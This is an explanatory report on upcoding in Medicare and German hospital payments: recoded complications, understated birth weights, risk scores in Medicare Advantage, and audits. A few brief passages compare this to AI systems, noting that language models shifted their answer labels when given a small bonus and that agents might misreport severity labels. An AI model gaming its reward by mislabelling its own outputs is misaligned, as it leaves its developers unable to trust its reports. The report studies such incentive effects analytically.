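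Hospitals responded far less than some language models do. When the average payment gap between diagnosis groups nearly doubled, from about 0.25 to 0.45, about two patients in a hundred changed groups as a result. In the AdaptThink experiments, a small bonus changed the label on a large share of the answers.

For-profit hospitals recoded the most. Until 1987, the share of younger patients with a recorded complication had risen at the same pace at for-profit, non-profit and government hospitals. Over the next two years it rose by about 6 percentage points at for-profit hospitals, compared with 2 at non-profit and 3 at government hospitals. For-profit hospitals recorded more complications across diagnoses, but they were no more sensitive than the others to how much extra a complication paid. This fits a former manager's account that the largest for-profit chain rewarded managers for getting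 patients into the "with complications" groups.

### Did patients get different care?

Dafny found no sign that any type of hospital admitted more patients in the affected groups, although a higher price might encourage this. Nor did these patients generally stay longer, have more operations or die less often, as they might have if hospitals had treated them better to attract others. For every extra dollar a group brought in, hospitals spent at most about 13 cents more on that group's patients. However, hospitals did spend more on groups made up mainly of planned admissions, and large and teaching hospitals used more intensive care.

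Hospitals that gained more from the reform spent the extra money on patients in general, rather than concentrating it on those whose diagnoses had become more lucrative. These hospitals also grew. A 1 percent rise in a hospital's average price was associated with 1.7 percent more admissions.

German hospitals responded differently. *Price and Income Effects of Hospital Reimbursements* (Bäuml, Dette and Pollmann, 2021) used data on more than 160 million admissions, covering every German hospital from 2005 to 2016. It found that when the price of one DRG rose by 1 percent, hospitals treated about 0.2 percent more patients in it. Dafny points out that American hospitals may not have noticed in 1988 that a pair of DRGs had become more lucrative overall, because the price of one rose while the price of the other fell.

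In 1990, Medicare cut every DRG weight by 1.22 percent to correct its mistakes. This saved $1.13 billion a year, more than hospitals had gained by recoding. But the cut applied equally to hospitals that had recoded patients and those that hadn't, and it left the reward for recording a complication almost as large as before.

### Pneumonia and the owner of the hospital

In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, Silverman and Skinner (2001) studied pneumonia and other respiratory infections, which doctors often find hard to tell apart. Medicare paid about $2,000 more for the other infections than for pneumonia. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained non-profit, 23 at those that remained for-profit, and 37 at those that converted to for-profit ownership.

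This evidence comes from comparing hospitals with different owners, not from a sudden change in price. Sicker patients could explain the differences only if they had increasingly gone to for-profit hospitals, especially those that had just changed owners. Death rates among these patients were also falling, according to Dafny's summary of the study. Ownership doesn't fully explain the upcoding, though, because non-profit hospitals in areas dominated by for-profit ones were almost as likely to upcode.

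After 1996, the share in the expensive group dropped significantly, which Silverman and Skinner attribute to lawsuits and bad publicity. Lawsuits don't change how many patients have respiratory infections, so many of the earlier codes were probably unjustified. But hospitals worried about being sued might also have stopped reporting some true diagnoses that were hard to defend.

### Newborns just under the threshold

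A baby's birth weight should leave much less room for opinion than whether a patient has pneumonia or another infection. Germany began paying for newborn care by DRG in 2003, with large jumps in price at eight birth weights between 600 and 2,500 grams. In 2010, a hospital received an average of €13,848 for a surviving baby of 1,500 to 1,999 grams and €27,205 for one of 1,250 to 1,499 grams. Recording 1,490 grams instead of 1,510 could therefore raise the payment by more than €13,000.

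Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, examined about 10 million births from 1996 to 2010. In 2008, German hospitals recorded 742 babies with weights from 1,480 to 1,499 grams and only 65 with weights from 1,500 to 1,519. Birth weights don't naturally drop off that sharply. Jürges and Köberlein fitted a smooth curve to the weights and estimated that between 2003 and 2010 hospitals had shifted the recorded weights of about 12,000 babies below a payment threshold, for which they received €114 million. The threshold at 1,500 grams accounted for 40 percent of the money.

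Better scales can't explain this. Midwives used to round many weights to exactly 1,500 grams, which counts as above the threshold, and digital scales would put some of those babies below it. But that would bring the share below the threshold closer to half, not to 92 percent. Better scales would also have shifted the recorded weights around 1,300 and 1,700 grams, where the payment doesn't change. Jürges and Köberlein found no such shift there or among stillborn babies, for whom hospitals receive no payment for newborn care.

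Hospitals recorded false weights mainly when doing so increased their payment. Some hospitals transfer very small babies elsewhere for treatment, so they gain nothing by understating their weight. The presence of a specialist in newborn care before the birth suggests that the hospital would treat the baby itself, and in those cases the estimated rate of recoding was 25 percentage points higher.

Staff also chose which babies' weights to understate. If a baby dies within four days, the hospital receives a flat €3,037 whatever the recorded weight. Staff were less likely to understate the weights of babies who responded so poorly in the first minutes that they would probably die. Among the others, they tended to choose babies born unusually early for their weight, who need longer and more expensive care. A hospital interested only in money would have understated the weight of every baby likely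 to survive, since doing so didn't change the cost of care. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that doctors and midwives found it easier to falsify a weight when doing so brought the payment closer to the cost of treatment.

The false weights don't seem to have affected the babies' care. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann studied all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found that babies recorded below a payment threshold received neither more nor better care as a result.

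An auditor could do little about this, because newborns lose about a tenth of their weight in the first few days. Weighing the baby later can't show whether a recorded birth weight of 1,490 grams was really 1,510. The chance of catching a false weight is close to zero, so the fine needed to deter one is enormous.

### Severity groups and the rise in severe cases

On 1 October 2007, Medicare introduced its current severity levels to match payments more closely to how sick patients were. The levels distinguish major complications from others. Sen (2014), in *Hospital responses to price changes*, calls this the most significant change to DRGs since Medicare adopted them. Medicare also tightened the definition of a complication. A chronic disease had often counted, but now usually only an acute illness or a sudden worsening of a chronic one did. Among patients in 2006, 77.7 percent had a complication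 under the old definition, but only 40.3 percent would have had one under the new definition.

Severe cases then became steadily more common. *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024) analysed 38 million hospital stays in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin. Between 2011 and 2019, stays at the highest severity level rose 41 percent, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents. The average length of stay remained at 4.9 days.

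Prices did not change suddenly in these years, so Crespin and colleagues estimated how hospitals would have coded later patients if their coding habits had stayed the same. They measured how the severity level depended on age, sex, race, insurance, existing conditions, length of stay and hospital among earlier patients, then applied the same relationships to later ones. They predicted 19.4 severe stays per 1,000 residents in 2019, an increase of 13 percent. The actual rate was 4.8 higher, and they attribute that difference, about two-thirds of the growth, to changes in coding.

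The associated payments in 2019 were an estimated $14.6 billion, including $5.8 billion from private insurers and $4.6 billion from Medicare. The increase was largest for heart failure, where hospitals moved up to 27 percent of all stays to the highest level. Among patients with simple pneumonia, the share with one common code for acute respiratory failure rose from 9.0 percent in 2016 to 16.7 percent in 2019.

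Several assumptions carry these estimates:

- **Patients who look alike in the data are equally sick.** Crespin and colleagues had no medical charts. If patients became sicker in ways the billing data don't show, some of the supposed recoding was real illness. For this reason they call their estimate an upper bound.
- **Length of stay means the same thing throughout.** If hospitals learned to send equally sick patients home sooner, the model would mistake them for healthier ones. Letting the effect of length of stay vary with a hospital's technology and quality hardly changed the result, which is some reassurance.
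- **Hospitals recorded existing conditions consistently.** The index of these conditions rose by 14 percent from 2011 to 2015 and by 19 percent from 2016 to 2019. If part of that rise was also more diligent coding, the model predicted too many severe cases and *underestimated* the recoding.
- **Nothing changed between 2015 and 2016.** American hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes at that point, and the two sets aren't comparable. Crespin and colleagues therefore assumed that the rate of recoding stayed the same across the switch.

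The dollar figure also depends on the assumption that each recoded stay would otherwise have been at the second-highest level. Recoding raised payments by an estimated 1.7 percent, so $14.6 billion implies total payments of about $860 billion. That is far too much for five states with a fifth of the country's hospital stays, so the figure is also based on treating the other states as similar. But the five states differed a lot, with recoding affecting an extra 3.6 percent of stays in New York and 14.5 percent in Washington.

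Crespin and colleagues define upcoding more broadly than the rest of this report. They count any systematic move to higher severity levels as upcoding, even if every new diagnosis is true.

### Diagnoses that went unrecorded

Many of the new diagnoses may well be true ones that hospitals used to leave out, because recording a diagnosis takes work. A doctor has to notice the condition and write it down, and the hospital's coders need evidence before they can bill for it. For diabetes, that usually means a blood test result within a defined range. Without that result or an earlier record confirming the disease, the coders should leave it out, even if the patient obviously has diabetes. When the diagnosis pays more, it becomes worthwhile to order the test, question the doctor or hire another coder. Better software can have the same effect by making the work cheaper.

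Dafny's result could reflect better recording of real complications or more false reports. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients in a group have a major complication. The hospital records it for 48 of them and falsely reports it for 2 of the other 40, so 50 patients have the top code. If 52 have the code after a price rise, the hospital may have documented two more real complications or invented two, and the bills would look the same. Before 1988, hospitals had no financial reason to record complications in patients over 69, so many real ones must have gone unreported.

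In *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2019) tried to separate the two explanations, which they call costly coding and bill inflation. They used all Medicare hospital stays from 2005 to 2009, a period that includes the switch to severity groups. Before the switch, hospitals reported more top codes when the price gap widened, as Dafny had found, but the effect was very small. An increase of 1 in the weight gap, worth about $6,300, went with a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the share of top codes, compared with 7.7 points in Dafny's estimate for younger patients.

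After the switch, a wider gap was no longer associated with more top codes. Gowrisankaran and colleagues take this as evidence against bill inflation, but the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −5.5 to +0.7 percentage points, so the effect could have been as large as before.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues' main evidence that thorough coding takes effort comes from electronic medical records. These systems carry old diagnoses forward and prompt doctors for the details that a code requires. That help became more valuable when Medicare tightened its definitions. The researchers compared 1,696 hospitals that had such a system by 2006 with 325 that had none in 2009. Right after Medicare's change, the share of top codes rose an average of 1.64 percentage points more at the hospitals with electronic records than at the others. Their patients didn't start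 travelling further or having more procedures, so a change in the mix of patients probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the software can make it easier to justify false complications as well as to document real ones.

To rule this out, they looked at codes that lose hospitals money. From October 2008, Medicare stopped paying extra for certain preventable complications that patients developed in hospital, such as some urinary infections. A hospital that wanted to inflate its bills would avoid reporting them. But when a patient had one of these conditions, hospitals with electronic records were about 2 percentage points more likely than other hospitals to report that it had developed in hospital. This was mainly because they were less likely to leave blank the field for whether the patient already had the condition on arrival.

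This shows that electronic records make coding more complete, even when that costs the hospital money. The extra top codes elsewhere may not have been true, because a hospital could fill in a compulsory field correctly and still exaggerate a profitable diagnosis. In a 2022 revision, Gowrisankaran and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals had a reason to report these complications accurately, because Medicare's audits could otherwise lose them money and damage their reputations.

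The last comparison was between surgical and non-surgical patients. Surgeons use electronic records less than other doctors do, and only medical conditions count as complications, so the software should help less with surgical patients. After the switch, hospitals with electronic records reported 2.2 percentage points more top codes for non-surgical patients and 2.0 fewer for surgical ones. The non-surgical result is what we would expect if coding is costly, but explaining the surgical result requires the extra assumption that electronic records made documentation harder for surgeons who hadn't learned to use them well.

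Gowrisankaran and colleagues have softened their conclusions over time. In the 2019 version, they called the evidence "contrary to bill inflation". In the current summary, they put the effect of electronic records at 1.25 percentage points, leave out the preventable complications, and offer their model as "one coherent way to reconcile" the findings. They make a good case that the cost of documentation affects what hospitals report, but a much weaker one that hospitals had stopped inflating bills.

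The effort of coding also can't explain the German birth weights, because writing "1,490" is no harder than writing "1,510". Effort is most plausible as an explanation for conditions that a doctor could easily overlook or fail to document, including many of the complications that American hospitals report.

Accurate diagnoses can still make a payer spend too much. Medicare sets the price of a severe case from the average cost of past patients with that label. If hospitals start correctly giving the label to patients with milder complications, the old price is too high for the new mix of patients. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated in 2019 that Medicare would pay an extra $1.04 billion a year if all hospitals coded as completely as those that had adopted electronic records early.

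### Judging a single label

All these studies count labels, which reveals little about any one patient. Without manipulation, about 400 of the 807 German babies recorded within 20 grams of the 1,500-gram threshold in 2008 should have fallen on each side. At least 340 of the 742 weights recorded just below it were therefore probably false, but nobody can tell which ones.

In Dafny's data on American severity codes, about 66 percent of younger patients in the paired groups had the better-paid code, and the wider price gap accounted for only about 1.5 percentage points of that. The price change therefore led to roughly one in 44 of the better-paid codes, and even those may have described real complications.

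Comparing labels from before and after a price change also misses false labels that were present in both periods. German hospitals already recorded suspiciously many babies just under 1,000 and 1,500 grams before 2003, when they were still paid by the day. The comparison measures only how much labeling changed with the price, which can be small even where false labels are common.

Someone has to examine the case to judge whether a single label is correct. Dafny cites a review of medical charts that attributed more than a third of the admissions in Medicare's heart-failure group to upcoding. But checking the chart doesn't help if the person who wrote it entered the false value, as with the birth weights.

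An AI developer can save a faulty program and its test logs, then show them to copies of a model trained under different penalties, whereas Medicare can't send the same patient through the same hospital twice at different prices. If one copy labels the error "serious" and another labels it "minor", the error can't explain the difference. Unless the case is borderline, one of the labels is wrong, and the developer knows which program to inspect.

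## The same patients under two payment rules

Medicare's two branches come close to an experiment that puts the same patients under two payment rules. An extra diagnosis from a doctor's visit usually raises the payment in Medicare Advantage but not in traditional Medicare. If the same people had higher risk scores in Medicare Advantage, the payment rule would be the likely reason.

However, people choose their branch, so the two groups may differ in health. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) puts the average risk score for 2021 at 1.26 in Medicare Advantage and 1.07 for a comparable group in traditional Medicare. Insurers may have recorded more diagnoses, or sicker people may have joined. If Medicare mistakes illness for coding, it will cut money that insurers need to treat sick members, and if it mistakes coding for illness, it will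 pay insurers extra just for recording more diagnoses.

### What a county's average reveals

Geruso and Layton found a way to tell the two apart, which they set out in an NBER working paper and published in 2020. They looked at the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county, in both branches. If sick people move from one branch to the other, each branch's average changes but the county's doesn't. If joining Medicare Advantage raises a person's score, the county's average rises as more people join.

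Suppose a county has 100 people on Medicare. In traditional Medicare, the 50 healthy ones would each score 0.5 and the 50 sick ones 1.5, for an average of 1. Private insurers record enough extra diagnoses to add 0.1 to each member's score. At first, 20 people are in Medicare Advantage, all of them sick, and then 10 more join:

| Members of Medicare Advantage | Average in Medicare Advantage | Average in traditional Medicare | County average |
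|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sick people | 1.60 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| 10 healthy people join | 1.27 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 10 sick people join instead | 1.60 | 0.79 | 1.03 |

The difference between the branches mostly reflects who joined. The county's average score rises by 0.01 regardless of who joins. Dividing that by the 10-percentage-point rise in enrolment gives 0.1, which is exactly what coding adds to each enrollee's score.

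The method works only if the county's health didn't change for some other reason as enrolment grew. Geruso and Layton used the rapid growth in private enrolment that began in 2006, after a change in the law, and varied widely between counties. The timing provides a further check, because a risk score depends on the previous year's diagnoses. New members arrive with scores based on their old records, so insurers' coding should affect the county's average only a year later.

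When a county's Medicare Advantage share rose by 10 percentage points, its average score rose by 0.64 points. This implies that a person scores 6.4 percent higher in their first year in Medicare Advantage than they would have in traditional Medicare. By the second year, the difference may reach 8.7 percent. For illness to raise a county's average score by 6.4 percent, 39 percent of its Medicare population would have to develop diabetes.

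Geruso and Layton also followed people in Massachusetts as they turned 65 and became eligible for Medicare. While they still had commercial insurance, the gap in scores between those who would later choose Medicare Advantage and those who would choose traditional Medicare was stable. The gap jumped once they entered Medicare. It is hard to attribute that jump to differences in who chose each program, because any earlier difference in health should already have shown in their scores.

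Geruso and Layton call the whole difference upcoding, but they define it to cover everything from fraud to extra tests that patients value. Their estimates therefore measure coding intensity and don't show how many of the extra diagnoses were false.

### Insurers that share an owner with the doctors

An insurer benefits from a fuller record, but the doctor writes it. Geruso and Layton found that scores in plans owned by doctors or hospitals, where the same organisation keeps the records and receives the payment, were 16 percent higher than in traditional Medicare, nearly three times the effect in other plans. Close ties between insurers and doctors could also improve care, and doctors who know more about their patients may record more for that reason.

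Common ownership doesn't always produce high scores. According to AJMC (2025), Kaiser Permanente, which combines an insurer with its own hospitals and doctors, had lower risk scores than the industry average in 2021, though its members may have been healthier.

Insurers without their own doctors can tie doctors' pay to recorded diagnoses, search patients' charts for diagnoses the doctor never billed, or send a nurse to a member's home to record conditions. Arnold Ventures (2026) cites a MedPAC finding that about half of the extra coding comes from chart reviews and health risk assessments, the questionnaires insurers use to look for conditions.

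Without any correction, Geruso and Layton's estimates imply excess payments of about $10.2 billion a year, or $650 per member. Medicare began reducing all Medicare Advantage scores by a fixed percentage in 2010 and raised that percentage later. How much of the excess remained depends on which of the estimates applies:

| Reduction in all scores | Left of a 6.4% difference (first year) | Left of an 8.7% difference (second year) | Left of a 16% difference (provider-owned plans) |
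|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 8.7% | 16% |
| 3.41% (2010) | 2.8% | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| 4.91% (2014) | 1.2% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| 5.91% (2018) | 0.1% | 2.3% | 9.1% |

If the cost falls in proportion to the remaining first-year difference, the 2010 correction would have cut it from $10.2 billion to about $4.4 billion, the 2014 correction to about $1.9 billion, and the 2018 correction to nearly zero. But most members stay longer than a year, and Geruso and Layton considered even the 2018 correction too small.

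### Inferring coding from deaths

Insurers can add diagnoses to members' records but can't add or remove deaths, so *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) uses death rates to estimate how much coding raises risk scores in individual contracts between Medicare and an insurer. If two contracts have members of the same age and death rate but one has risk scores 10 percent higher, the difference probably comes from coding rather than sicker members. Because death rates reflect health, the method accounts for sicker people choosing some contracts over others. An AI developer could similarly compare an agent's severity labels with an outcome the agent doesn't report, such as how many customers ask for lost data back.

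Using 2014 data, the study estimated that coding raised scores by 8.4 percent on average. This is close to Geruso and Layton's second-year figure, although they used a different method and mostly earlier data. The estimates ranged from 3.4 to 12.7 percent among the eight largest insurers and from 1.1 to 22.2 percent among the 20 largest contracts. Provider-owned plans again coded more intensely than others, as did large plans, older plans and those with high ratings for quality.

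The result for highly rated plans points to a possible weakness in the method. If a plan provides better care and fewer of its members die, those members will look healthier than they are, and the method could mistake their real illnesses for extra coding.

### One correction for every insurer

In 2014, Medicare reduced every score by 4.91 percent, but 68.1 percent of members were in contracts where coding had raised scores by more than that. Among large insurers, coding had added between 3.4 and 12.7 percent, so scores after the reduction ranged from 1.7 percent too low to 7.2 percent too high.

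A correction that matches the average would fix only the total. A reduction of about 7.7 percent would offset the average inflation of 8.4 percent, but the first insurer's scores would then be 4.6 percent too low and the second's still 4 percent too high. Medicare would underpay insurers that record relatively little and overpay those that record the most, which could then offer more generous benefits and attract more members.

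The uniform correction also hardly changes the incentive to record more diagnoses. After a 5.9 percent reduction, a diagnosis that would have brought in $1,000 still brings in $941. An insurer that records no more than doctors do in traditional Medicare loses the 5.9 percent anyway, and the easiest way to recover it is to find more diagnoses.

These differences have persisted. MedPAC estimates that in 2024 eight insurers had scores more than 20 percent above those of similar people in traditional Medicare, while 16 percent of members were in plans whose extra coding was below the official correction. USC Schaeffer Center's *Improving Medicare Advantage by accounting for large differences in upcoding across plans* (2025) cites an earlier MedPAC estimate of a 15-point range among the eight largest insurers. AJMC reports that UnitedHealth Group received 42 percent of the $33 billion that extra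 coding brought insurers in 2021.

### The estimates of 2026

In March 2026, MedPAC projected that Medicare would spend 14 percent more on Medicare Advantage members that year than if they were in traditional Medicare. That is $76 billion, which MedPAC divides as follows:

| Source of the difference | Effect on spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Favourable selection | +$57 billion |
| Coding intensity, after the official correction | +$22 billion |
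| All other differences | −$3 billion |
| Total | +$76 billion |

Members can be sicker than average and still add to favourable selection if they cost less than their risk scores predict. Even perfect coding wouldn't remove this difference, so a dispute over coding alone concerns less than a third of the total.

Such a dispute began in January 2026 with *An Updated Analysis of Coding Pattern Differences in Medicare Advantage*, by Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp, who hold senior posts at CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. They estimated that coding added only 1.5 to 2 percent to scores after the official correction. Buck (2026), in a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which lobbies for Medicare Advantage, contrasted this with a MedPAC estimate of 10 percent and argued that the lower estimate exposed major flaws in MedPAC's method. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported that Amol Navathe,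 by then MedPAC's chair, defended its analysis at an insurer lobby event in September.

### Which payment model, and which year

The 10 percent and 1.5 to 2 percent figures both describe coding in 2022, but under different payment models. From 2024 to 2026, Medicare phased in a new model, V28, which no longer pays for about 2,000 diagnosis codes that insurers could easily overuse. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, explain that Albanese and colleagues calculated what scores the 2022 diagnoses would have produced under V28, then measured the difference from traditional Medicare much as MedPAC does.

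According to *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief from the health-policy research group KFF, Albanese and colleagues also put the 2022 figure at 10 percent under the old model. So the two sides agree about 2022, and the contrast in Buck's memo measures the effect of the new model.

They also roughly agree on the size of that effect. MedPAC (2026), in a letter to CMS, estimated that extra coding in 2024 was 8.8 percentage points lower under the new model than under the old one. The drop from 10 percent to between 1.5 and 2 percent is 8 to 8.5 points.

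KFF attributes the remaining difference, between 1.5 to 2 percent and MedPAC's current estimate of about 4 percent, to the year, since coding intensity has tended to grow and MedPAC's figure is for 2026. Based on MedPAC's own numbers, this growth seems to be mostly a forecast. MedPAC estimated that in 2024, with a third of the new model in place, coding raised scores by about 14 percent before the official correction. Each further third removes 2.9 points, so the full model would have left about 8.2 percent, or roughly 2 percent after the correction, which nearly matches the result for 2022.

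MedPAC gets from there to 4 percent by projecting growth of about one percentage point a year up to 2026. Past experience makes that plausible. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, point out that extra coding after the correction was also about 4 percent in 2018 and 2019 and then rose to about 10 percent by 2022. But the forecasts can be well off. When data for 2024 arrived, MedPAC lowered its 2025 estimate of extra coding before the correction from 16.4 to 12.5 percent, a change about as large as the effect now in dispute.

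Albanese and colleagues assume insurers don't respond to the new model. Adler and colleagues conclude that this probably overstates how much the model will reduce coding, because insurers and doctors may concentrate on the diagnoses that still pay. On a 2026 Health Affairs podcast, Ippolito called the analysis static for this reason and said insurers "reoptimize" whenever the rules change. He also cited an article in which Michael Chernew, then MedPAC's chair, and colleagues argued that the two sets of estimates were largely consistent.

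In *CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare* (2025), the insurers' trade group AHIP had earlier drawn a similar conclusion, arguing that CMS had rejected MedPAC's figures by keeping the correction at 5.9 percent, the legal minimum. But CMS could agree with the figures and still have reasons not to raise the correction. MedPAC itself wrote to CMS that the effects of coding had grown so large that they had to be reduced gradually to keep the insurance market stable.

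### Which people to compare

MedPAC's estimate of coding depends on whom it treats as similar. It first divides the average risk score in Medicare Advantage by the average in traditional Medicare. It then does the same with scores based only on demographic facts such as age and sex, and divides the first ratio by the second:

(R_MA / R_TM) / (D_MA / D_TM)

R stands for the full risk scores and D for the demographic ones. If full scores are 15.5 percent higher in Medicare Advantage and demographic scores are 5 percent higher, the result is 1.155 / 1.05 = 1.10. MedPAC would then say that coding raised scores by 10 percent.

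MedPAC's method attributes every difference in diagnoses between people of the same age and sex to coding, a limitation that MedPAC (2026) acknowledged in a conference presentation. In the invented county, where only sick people had joined, scores in Medicare Advantage were 83 percent higher. If everyone there had the same demographic score, the method would attribute that whole difference to coding, although coding raised the members' scores by only 7 percent. If healthier people had joined instead, the method would underestimate the effect of coding. Geruso and Layton's method avoids this problem but requires a period when enrolment grows quickly and unevenly.

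Albanese and colleagues compared the branches in much the same way, so their result can't show whether MedPAC's comparison is right. If members really are sicker than others of their age, both estimates are too high.

Choices of method have changed MedPAC's results before. It used to follow groups of people over time and compare how fast their scores grew in the two branches. For growth up to 2021, MedPAC (2023) got 10.8 percent with its original version of that method and 13.2 percent with a revised one. According to an industry report Buck cites, a later change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments for 2024, although Medicare Advantage hadn't changed. This is a reasonable objection to treating any single figure as precise, but it doesn't show that the lower estimate was better or that the overpayment is small.

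More money depends on the estimate of favourable selection, which raises a similar problem. Researchers can compare people's earlier costs with what their risk scores predicted only if those people moved from traditional Medicare to Medicare Advantage, because people who chose Medicare Advantage from the start have no record of costs in traditional Medicare. Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues, who work for the insurer Humana, object in *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* (2026) that only about a third of members switched and that the others may have different cost patterns.

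If the other two-thirds cost exactly what their scores predict, the $57 billion would shrink to about $19 billion, and the total excess would fall from $76 billion to $38 billion, or about 7 percent. That is an extreme assumption, and the others could also cost less than the switchers did, which would make the total larger. MedPAC considers its estimates of selection "reasonably robust" and in line with other research. The Congressional Budget Office, Congress's official budget forecaster, also expects Medicare Advantage to cost more, but by 5 to 10 percent, according to CRFB's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026).

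### Whether a true diagnosis can cause an overpayment

Better data wouldn't settle whether these estimates should include accurate diagnoses. In an example from KFF, an insurer reviews the chart of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity. Reporting this diagnosis brings the insurer nearly $2,000 more a year. The insurer could fairly say that it reported his health accurately and that traditional Medicare's records are incomplete.

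MedPAC counts this as an overpayment because of how Medicare sets the price of a diagnosis. Medicare estimates the prices from the costs and diagnoses of people in traditional Medicare, where doctors often leave conditions unrecorded. According to MedPAC's letter, the cost of treating an unrecorded condition is then counted in the prices of other factors, including a person's age and sex.

Suppose 100 people of the same age and sex are in traditional Medicare. Each costs $9,000 a year, and diabetes adds $4,500 for the 20 who have it. Doctors record the disease in only 10 of those 20. The 90 people without a recorded diagnosis include the other 10 with diabetes, so they cost an average of $9,500. The 10 with a recorded diagnosis cost $13,500 each. Medicare therefore sets a basic price of $9,500 and adds $4,000 for diabetes.

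An insurer with 100 identical members records all 20 cases. It receives 100 × $9,500 + 20 × $4,000 = $1,030,000, but treating the same members in traditional Medicare would cost $990,000. Medicare pays 4 percent too much even though every diagnosis is true, because it pays for the 10 extra cases twice, once through the higher basic price and again through the diagnosis.

So MedPAC is right to count true diagnoses when the purpose is to set payments. Judging whether an insurer has cheated requires excluding them, which none of these methods can do. A fuller record can also help patients if it leads to treatment. Geruso and Layton allow for this in their model, but they conclude that insurers will still spend more on finding diagnoses than the information is worth, because each diagnosis also brings in a payment.

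Medicare could avoid paying twice by setting its prices from the records and costs of Medicare Advantage members. If all 20 cases of diabetes were on record when Medicare set the prices, the basic price would be $9,000 and the addition $4,500, and the insurer would receive exactly $990,000. The law requires the 5.9 percent correction only until Medicare adopts a model based on those data. An AI developer would face a similar choice if it set penalties from one model's incomplete labels and then trained a more thorough model. With the new prices, Medicare would pay the right amount on average for true diagnoses, but an insurer would gain $4,500 instead of $4,000 from each case of diabetes it invented.

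## What audits and enforcement found, and whether they changed coding

The comparisons between Medicare's two branches estimate how much extra coding there is, but someone has to read the medical records to find out which diagnoses are false. CMS has done this for Medicare Advantage payments going back to 2007, though for most of that time it checked few contracts and recovered little money.

### How an audit becomes a bill

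These audits, which CMS calls risk adjustment data validation, enforce the rule that a medical record from a face-to-face visit must support every diagnosis an insurer submits for payment. *Brief of Economists and Health Policy Scholars as Amicus Curiae* (Fiedler, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a court filing in support of the government, describes how the audits developed.

CMS begins by sampling members from one of an insurer's contracts. For payment years up to 2017, it audited about 5 percent of contracts a year and sampled 201 members in each. Under a CMS (2026) memo, samples now range from 35 to 200 members, and insurers have five months to obtain those members' records from doctors and hospitals. For payments made in 2020, the deadline was 28 August 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions*.

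Medical coders working for CMS then check whether the records support the diagnoses that raised each member's payment. If the records don't support a diagnosis, CMS treats the whole payment for it as an error, even if the patient has the condition.

How much the insurer repays depends mainly on whether CMS extrapolates from the errors in the sample to the whole contract. Suppose a contract has 40,000 members, and unsupported diagnoses bring the insurer an average of $500 per member, or $20 million in all. A sample of 200 members would account for about $100,000 of that. If CMS recovers only that amount, the insurer keeps the other $19.9 million.

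The HHS Office of Inspector General, which runs its own audits, audited Humana's Louisiana business. It found $553,049 in overpayments in its sample and estimated at least $10.5 million in total, as Becker's reported in *Humana received $10.5M in Medicare Advantage overpayments, OIG audit finds*. Here too, the overpayments in the sample were a small share of the estimated total, about 5 percent.

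For the invented contract, the average repayment also depends on how many contracts CMS audits:

| Contracts audited | What CMS recovers | Average repayment per $100 of unsupported gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Sampled members only | 2.5 cents |
| 5% | Whole contract | $5 |
| All | Sampled members only | 50 cents |
| All | Whole contract | $100 |

These figures assume that auditors recognise every unsupported diagnosis. Even in the last row, the insurer only repays the money auditors identify, so it still profits from any unsupported diagnosis they miss. CEI's *Top-down management can't fix upcoding in Medicare Advantage*, an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, calls audits and Medicare's other remedies "speed bumps" that leave the incentive to upcode unchanged. That is a fair description of the first row, but auditing every contract and extrapolating would remove most of the gain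 from unsupported codes.

Extrapolation also magnifies the auditors' mistakes, as the consultancy Analysis Group (2026) points out. In the invented contract, each sampled member represents 200. Fiedler and colleagues cite a MedPAC figure of about $3,400 a year for an additional diagnosis among the 20 most common conditions. If a coder wrongly rejects one such diagnosis, that amount is multiplied by 200, adding about $680,000 to the insurer's bill.

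### The insurers' case for a deduction

CMS spent about $150 million auditing payments from 2011 to 2013 and estimated that $683 million was improper. By 2023, it had recovered none of the improper payments. In early 2026, the recoveries were still "expected soon", according to *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans*, a notice from the care home association AHCA/NCAL.

Fiedler and colleagues attribute the delay to the fee-for-service adjuster, a deduction that CMS announced in 2012. CMS planned to measure the payment error from unsupported diagnoses in traditional Medicare and charge insurers only for errors above that level. It never applied the adjuster in a completed audit.

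Insurers have a serious argument for the adjuster, because Medicare bases its payments to them on data from traditional Medicare, which also contain unsupported diagnoses. Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare cost $9,000 each, plus $4,500 for anyone with diabetes. Doctors record diabetes in 20 of them, four of whom don't have it. Those 20 cost $12,600 on average, so Medicare pays insurers only $3,600 extra for each recorded case.

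An insurer with 100 identical members and the same four errors receives $972,000, exactly what the members' care would cost in traditional Medicare. If an audit then takes back $3,600 for each error, the insurer ends up $14,400 short. With the adjuster, it would owe nothing unless it made more errors than traditional Medicare.

Humana also argued that doctors in traditional Medicare may have little reason to record all their patients' conditions, Healthcare Dive reported. This argument is weaker because, as the earlier diabetes example showed, unrecorded conditions raise the basic price, which benefits an insurer that records more.

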